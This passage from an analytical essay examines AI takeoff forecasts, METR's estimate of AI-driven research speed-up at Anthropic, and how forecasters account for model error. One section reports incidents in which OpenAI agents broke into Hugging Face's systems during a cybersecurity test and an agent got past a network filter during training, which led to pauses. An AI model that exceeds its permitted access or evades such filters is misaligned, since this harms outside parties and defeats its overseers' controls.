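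The amount of code Anthropic produces is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His inference depends on code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI-written code needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase is really fourfold.

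For its November report *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. For a separate question about the team's headcount, it was 40%.

If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. A team whose agents multiplied its labour by ten should be willing to give up 90% of its people. Similarly, if a team would give up 30% of its compute to keep its agents, the agents are worth as much to it as having 1.4 times the compute. If labour and compute each affect research speed with an exponent of 0.5, the agents make research 1.3 times as fast based on the labour estimate and 1.2 times as fast based on the compute estimate.

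The question is hypothetical, and team leaders may have been reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons other than output. OpenAI's agents may also help less than Anthropic's. But these answers are far below 12x, and the question, unlike the Slack polls, made people compare AI with something they would miss.

### A larger model, a late method or more experiments

A simpler explanation for the break in Anthropic's trend may be that Mythos Preview was a larger model, which could score higher without any change in how fast Anthropic does research. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. Judging from Anthropic's graph, its AECI score was about 161, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. On the old trend, two months would have added less than 3 points. Todd warned in May that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase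 in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend.

In Anthropic's calculations at the time, moving the break in the trend one model later, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, raised the estimated speed-up in growth from a factor of 1.86 to 4.28.

Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. The size of the jump also supports him. A 1.9x speed-up means about 14 extra points in a year, and Mythos was only about 5 points above the old trend, so the jump could account for a bit more than a third of the acceleration.

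METR's finding on training compute is also evidence against model size as the main cause. An outside estimate puts Mythos at $10^{27}$ FLOP, roughly on the industry's long-run trend, so it may not have been unusually large for its date. But if Anthropic's earlier models were below that trend, Mythos would still have been a jump in size for Anthropic.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the break to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. OpenAI began using it on a large scale before Anthropic did. On this reading, both companies got a similar gain from it, but Anthropic's came later and looks like the start of a new trend only because METR compares Anthropic with its own past.

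The difference between 1.9x for Anthropic and 1.4x for all developers fits this explanation, and so do the areas in which AI progress sped up. Epoch AI found an earlier industry-wide acceleration in three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on a fourth measure, WeirdML, had not sped up in the same way, although Epoch AI had only about a year of older data for it.

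A gain of this kind can be large for a while without making total training compute grow any faster. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of the compute for a training run. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third would multiply it by another 5.5. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that progress would slow for this reason. Time horizons were then growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024, and the post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable part of compute spending.

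METR has a partial answer. It accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, when a late gain from reinforcement learning should have been most visible, but thinks that AI's help explains most of the acceleration now. It also had data on the compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could have noticed a surge in reinforcement learning that wasn't visible in the total compute. One company's late start explains the 1.4x figure less easily, since that figure includes the developers that started early. But readers can't check METR's answer without the redacted data.

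Faster growth in compute for experiments could also have caused the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic's experiment compute could have grown faster while its training runs stayed on trend. The company rented much more compute in 2026. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of the acceleration came from AI.

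More experiments alone would probably not be enough. If the return to experiment compute is 0.5, Anthropic would need four times the experiment compute of the old trend to double the pace of its software progress, and nine times to triple it. But smaller increases in experiment compute and in the number of researchers would multiply each other's effect. If both have exponents of 0.5, 50% more researchers and twice the experiment compute would make software progress 1.7 times as fast without any help from AI.

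These explanations could all be true. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in 2025, a larger model could have added to it in the spring, and AI agents could have kept it going since. If so, a forecasting model adjusted as if AI had caused the whole 1.9x would overestimate the feedback, and one that left out the acceleration because it started with other causes would underestimate it.

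### Short tasks in real offices

Naam's objection is about what AI systems do in daily research, regardless of their benchmark scores. His November essay uses data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to AI. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment Naam made in AI's favour, because some failures come from ambiguous requests, impossible tasks or faulty tools.

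Benchmarks imply much longer tasks than OpenAI's and Google's real figures. Among models that METR has tested, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time roughly doubled with every five ECI points. Naam uses this rule to predict task lengths from newer models' scores, and the predictions are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100. METR had expected some difference because it bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained in Naam's predictions.

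Naam thinks the growth rates matter more than the gap. A 100x gap is only about seven doublings, so it would soon stop mattering if the length of tasks AI can do grew as fast in real work as on benchmarks. But from June to October, OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or the forecast in *AI 2027*.

According to OpenAI's report on the same research, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

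We can reconcile the two accounts more easily by fitting a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, to each month's two success rates. This method is crude because such a curve always fits two points exactly. The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October, while the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones, so progress looks fast when measured at 50% success and slow at 80%.

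The lower success rate may be more relevant to the question of what caused a speed-up. If checking a result takes minutes and producing it takes hours, an agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of work. The higher rate matters more for full automation, because nobody would be there to catch the failures. Naam's data are therefore a stronger argument against an imminent takeoff than against METR's estimate of current progress. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, which doesn't require it to finish long tasks alone.

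Success also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The work that agents do badly would limit the total speed-up, as with partial automation in the Open Philanthropy model.

Use of the agents is growing fast anyway. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, and use at the 90th percentile roughly doubled to $23,000. Researchers evidently find the agents useful when the company pays, but their output may not have grown in proportion. Naam criticises Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration, for publishing much less of this kind of data. Without it, nobody can repeat his comparison there.

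### What a benchmark point is worth

All these estimates assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at every level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay from August 2026, argues that this isn't true of any measure of AI capability. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but a small step on a benchmark can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. If a point near the top of AECI represented only half as much real improvement as one lower down, most of the 1.9x acceleration would disappear, and if it represented twice as much, the true acceleration would be almost fourfold.

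METR acknowledges that AECI may exaggerate progress on research as a whole, because it mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to verify. But METR's caveats, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, also include evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published new tests of public models. They include work that is harder to verify, more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on capabilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable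 Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first test is close to a real part of AI research, and it needs research taste, which improves along with other abilities in several takeoff models. If taste is improving more slowly than coding, AI could have doubled progress on well-specified tasks by making engineers much faster, and the next doubling would be harder. That would also explain how Anthropic's models could speed up its research so much without yet making important contributions on their own.

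These tests are limited too, because they cover only public models, while the acceleration at Anthropic became clear only with unreleased ones. A result of zero useful evaluations also can't show whether models are close to producing a useful one or years away. In contrast to that result, researchers interviewed at Anthropic described "signs of life" in fully autonomous research.

Anthropic could narrow the disagreement with its own data. In his November statement, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report could give compute for reinforcement learning, compute for experiments and research staff as multiples of their October 2025 levels, which would tell competitors little about Anthropic's methods. If reinforcement learning's share of compute stopped rising in mid-2026 and AECI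 kept climbing at its faster pace, nostalgebraist's explanation would no longer account for the most recent months. If experiment compute had grown several times faster than before, METR's 80% figure would need to be rechecked.

The randomised experiments with research teams described earlier would test this more directly if some teams could use only last year's models for a month or two. A company in a race has little reason to slow down its own researchers, but even a small test would measure how much AI helps without relying on a benchmark trend or researchers' memories of how they used to work.

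## What the models leave out, and how often events fell outside their ranges

Better measurements would help modellers choose their parameters, but won't correct for a factor that the equations leave out. A simulation's interval reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, so it is probably too narrow unless the equations are certain to be right.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain how to correct for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about catastrophes with very low estimated probabilities. Every estimate depends on an argument that could be mistaken. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability of an event $X$ is

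$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that takeoff will last less than a year. A forecaster thinks the model's structure has a 60% chance of being right, and would put the chance of such a short takeoff at 20% if the structure is wrong. The forecast should then be $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4$, or 50%. Nobody can measure the 60% or the 20%, but a forecaster who reports the model's 70% unchanged is assuming that its structure is certain to be right.

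The same correction applies to intervals. Suppose a model's 80% interval for the length of takeoff is one to four years. A forecaster thinks the model has a 60% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, the true length has a 50% chance of falling outside the interval. The total chance of falling outside is then $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4$, or 32%, so one to four years is the forecaster's 68% interval.

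The correction matters most when a model gives an event a very low probability. If a model's estimate is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the real probability is one in a hundred, the total probability is about one in ten thousand. Almost all of that total comes from the chance that the model is wrong. One of the paper's examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of one lithium isotope, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

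### What reviewers thought was missing

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* is a review of Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, written by someone who follows machine-learning research closely. The reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity.

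The reviewer mainly worried that a new method could quickly take AI the rest of the way to full automation. The forecasting model assumes that software improves gradually, but a method such as chain-of-thought reasoning can let an AI do a different kind of thinking. A modeller could add this as a sudden jump in software efficiency. If effective compute grows 10x a year, a method equivalent to a 100x increase in effective compute would bring every later milestone forward by two years. Training reasoning models, from 2024, produced a smaller jump of this kind, equivalent to about a 10x increase on some benchmarks.

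The need for an undiscovered method could also cause a delay. Suppose full automation needs a discovery that has a 20% chance of arriving each year, so the average wait is five years. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, the average wait falls to six months, but if AI doesn't help, it stays at five years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists new paradigms as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger scale, large groups of agents, and AI that improves itself. Most takeoff models focus on scale and self-improvement.

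The reviewer also objected to calculating effective compute as software efficiency multiplied by training compute, because better methods can help more at larger scales. In published scaling experiments, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew as compute to the power of 0.18. Going from $10^{24}$ to $10^{36}$ FLOP would add a factor of about 150 that the model leaves out, and three such discoveries would together add a factor of several million. Gundlach and colleagues later measured a power of 0.39 in their experiments, so the reviewer had found a real omission years before most forecasters discussed it.

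Another objection concerned delays in putting improvements to use. If every improvement takes at least three months to reach the researchers, the speed of research today depends on the AI of three months ago. That AI had finite abilities, so research can't ever become infinitely fast, though it can still become very fast. The reviewer asked Davidson either to model such delays or to explain why they would shrink towards zero.

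In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt reviews *GATE*. He thought it was better than earlier models at showing how revenue from automation pays for chip factories. But as far as he could tell, its assumptions effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. He also noted that *GATE* does not allocate a separate share of compute to experiments.

When Greenblatt ran the model on Epoch AI's website, takeoff in the 95th percentile scenario was much slower than in his median forecast. He suspected that no choice of parameters would bring the model close to his view. He had spent only about three hours on the review and wasn't sure he understood every assumption. Still, the fact that an expert's median forecast fell outside the model's range is evidence that the range leaves out disagreement about the equations.

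### Data, feedback and checking

People who expect a slow takeoff often think a shortage of data will be the bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares Davidson's view with that of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI.

Davidson expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data. Far more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. An AI that had learned to pick up many digital tasks quickly might then need little human data to learn physical ones.

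Reed replies that much of the data doesn't exist yet. Some of it is knowledge that experts have never written down, and some would have to come from studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee at TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects such problems to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

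We can model this as time that faster thinking doesn't shorten. Suppose a year of research contains 42 weeks of thinking and coding and 10 weeks of waiting for data from the real world. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the year's work still takes 10.4 weeks, a fivefold speed-up. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 5.2x. Extra chips don't shorten the wait either, unless simulations can replace the real data.

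Spending could shorten the wait, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Transformer also cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of their compute. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says there are too few experts to design good ones. Genewein and colleagues think AI might get around a shortage by learning from its own actions, in simulations and in the real world. This works best where a program can check the result.

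AI is already much better at work that is easy to check than at other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on such programming tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. Its author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. The same AI's estimated time horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times as long on the easy-to-check tasks as on the company tasks, and a takeoff model that uses a single time horizon can't represent both.

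Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If AI research consists mostly of such tasks, the models may underestimate its speed. If people have to check most of the results, faster AI doesn't shorten the checking, just as it doesn't shorten the ten weeks of data collection.

### Pauses that depend on how AI behaves

None of the takeoff models described earlier includes a company that stops training because its AI has become hard to control. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic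 announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Zvi writes in *AI #197* (2026) that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out by early December.

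These pauses were short compared with the ranges in takeoff forecasts. A two-week halt delays progress by at most two weeks, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before despite its own pause. Longer pauses are harder to model because they depend on what AI does. Faster progress could cause more incidents, which would lead to more pauses. A modeller could assume that the chance of a pause rises with AI's capability, but would have only a few cases from 2026 to estimate that chance.

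A model can reasonably leave out pauses if readers know that its forecast assumes none. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a milestone arrives within a year if nobody deliberately slows down. If there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, which would cut the milestone's chance to 10%, the overall forecast is about 48%.

The likelihood of a long pause depends on politics, which AI forecasters have found harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not come true.

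### From AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in public several times, so its record shows how well its ranges held up. The table lists median forecasts for different milestones. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. A company has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

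| Date of forecast | Eli Lifland | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI in 2031 | |
| July 2025 | TED-AI in 2033 | |
| November 2025 | TED-AI in 2035 | |
| Around January 2026 | TED-AI in January 2035 | Automated coder in late 2029 |
| April 2026 | | Automated coder in mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR in about 2030 | SAR by about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

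In 2025, Lifland's dates moved later, partly because the team corrected errors in its model. They began to move earlier again in the spring of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder more than a year earlier, and moved Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had found two new ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and the other from AI companies' revenue. Both avoided the problem of deciding what time horizon an automated coder needs.

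Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7x speed-up in AI progress due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the fastest on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. On this measure, AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

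All the forecasters on the team now expect an SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They compared several methods:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
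| Extending the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only takeoff is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the equations and parameter ranges of the August model but discards every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. This attributes the error to the values drawn within those ranges. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would remain. In the median remaining run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's tests of public models suggest that they are still weak at tasks that need judgement, so some of these runs may match the 1.7x estimate for the wrong reason.

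When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7x in November had been accelerating even faster than that. An extra data point can change the forecast noticeably.

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and wrong equations as explanations for their error. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They found that each extra ECI point must recently have sped up research by a larger factor than earlier points did. A model with a constant effect per point would have left out this increase.

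Zvi notes that METR's own team also had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the most alarmed short-term predictions are still outliers. Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI expect them within a few years, not a few months.

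Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research, but not about the step from an SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more research milestone. Sceptics expect the step to need data from other fields, which METR didn't study.

Suppose the team forecasts a 70% chance of an SAR in 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. This implies that if an SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI has a 71% chance of following that same year. If we give that estimate 60% weight, and give 40% weight to a data bottleneck that would lower the chance to 5%, the overall chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 falls from 50% to 31%, even though the chance of an SAR is still 70%.

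### What one surprise does to trust in a model

A surprise should change how much a forecaster trusts a model, as well as the model's parameters. Suppose a forecaster had 80% trust in a model that gave a 1.7x speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% trust in another that gave it 30%. Before the event, the combined chance was 9.2%. After it, trust in the first model should be

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.04}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.30} = 0.35$$

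If the first model gives a 20% chance of an SAR in 2027 and the second gives 60%, the combined forecast rises from 28% to 46% without any change to either model.

This calculation assumes that the speed-up really was 1.7x. METR's estimate has a wide range, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose METR would have reached such an estimate 80% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Trust in the first model then falls only to 62%. Forecasters who changed their minds a lot after the report were either very confident in METR or hadn't trusted their earlier models much.

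The record before November was mixed. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts points out that the figure for how much AI was helping researchers was only 17% of the prediction. The overall grade depended mostly on benchmarks, data centres and similar measures.

The measure with the 17% grade is closely related to the one on which *AI 2027* was behind reality in November. AI's help may have grown quickly between the two assessments, but some of the change could be because METR had internal data that the earlier graders lacked. If so, the model's forecast of AI's help was less wrong than its makers' estimate of how much AI was already helping.

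Experts outside the AI safety community have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks can overstate progress in real work, so these results don't show that the experts are wrong about when AI will match people at most jobs.

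### Do unknown unknowns mostly cause delay?

Many forecasters move their dates later to allow for factors they haven't thought of. A fast takeoff needs many things to go right, so a factor they missed seems more likely to delay it than to speed it up. In April 2025, two versions of the *AI 2027* model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, partly because he thought the model might be mistaken or leave something out.

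Another reviewer of Davidson's report listed five omissions that would all delay AI, including bad training data, a lack of abstract reasoning and an invasion of Taiwan. The length of such a delay depends on the rest of the model. Changing a parameter for duplicated research moved full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the report's best-guess settings, but Kokotajlo replied that the same change added only two years with faster settings and three with his own.

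The following cases can test the claim that surprises mostly cause delay:

| Expectation | What happened | Direction of the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model: human-level AI around the 2050s | Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s | Faster |
| Greenblatt: time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025 | Progress was only about 50% faster than in the past | Slower |
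| *AI 2027*: overall progress in its first months | About 65% of the predicted pace | Slower |
| *AI 2027*: AI companies' revenue | 80% of the prediction at first, later above it | Slower, then faster |
| Redwood Research: a 4x longer horizon on easily checked tasks | About 20x | Faster |
| AI Futures Model: under 4% for a 1.7x speed-up | METR's estimate implies 1.7x | Faster |

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra's main assumptions held up well, since progress did come from compute and can be measured in effective compute. But her date now looks about twenty years too late. Davidson's later version included self-improving AI and gave 2043, which also seems late to the writer. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so neither forecast has been settled.

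In the other direction, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found good arguments for a jump in 2025 from much larger reinforcement learning runs. Developers did increase reinforcement learning, and the time horizon doubled faster, every 135 days compared with about 185 days in 2024, but no large jump occurred.

In these cases, forecasts of a sudden break with past trends were too fast in 2025 and forecasts of modest change were too slow in 2026, so they don't support a general rule that unknown unknowns cause delay. This pattern is weak evidence because there are only six cases, the same few people made most of the forecasts, and people remember large surprises better than small ones.

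Another reason to add time to a forecast is that delays can be much longer than advances. If a forecast made in November 2026 puts the median date for an SAR in mid-2027, the SAR can arrive at most about eight months early, but it could be decades late. Even if early and late surprises were equally common, they would push the average date later, though not necessarily the median.

In December 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies issued statements about recent advances in cryptography and urged a rapid change to new encryption. Zvi takes this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody had listed in advance. An unexpected ability like this could attract more money to AI or persuade governments to restrict training, so a modeller wouldn't know whether to count it as speeding up AI progress or slowing it down.

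### How forecasters allow for what they have missed

One remedy is to combine several models, as the AI Futures Project did in November. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because several of the methods use the same recent acceleration at Anthropic. If METR misread the cause of that acceleration, those methods could all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each method has a typical error of 12 months. The average of six methods would have a typical error of about 5 months if their errors were independent, but about 11 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Adding a model with different assumptions, such as one in which data limits progress, would help more than another extrapolation.

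Forecasters can also widen the tails of their distributions by giving more probability to very early and very late dates. This matters most for forecasts several years ahead. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year. If the true rate could be anything from 5x to 20x, the highest estimate after five years is 1,024 times the lowest. They warn that with errors growing this fast, the median may not be much use for making decisions. But a company or government can't use a distribution that allows almost any date to decide when to prepare. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that some hedging against unknown unknowns is wise, but that an imperfect probabilistic model is still better than none.

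The third remedy is to publish a personal forecast next to the model's result. Lifland did this in April 2025 with his forecast of 2030, so readers could see that he had added two or three years to the model's date. The AI Futures Project also states its overall judgement separately in its November update. If forecasters publish only the adjusted date, nobody can later tell whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

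Modellers can test their equations sooner by predicting things that happen before a takeoff. The reviewer of Davidson's report suggested running the model from 2012 to see whether it predicts the following ten years, though Davidson had probably fitted some parameters to those years. The reviewer also asked for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The August forecast of AI's effect on the pace of research was such a prediction, and because the team had published a probability for it, they could discover their error within three months. OpenAI has since proposed that outsiders could follow the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text. If modellers used a takeoff model to forecast perplexity each quarter, they could check four times a year whether the model had left something out.
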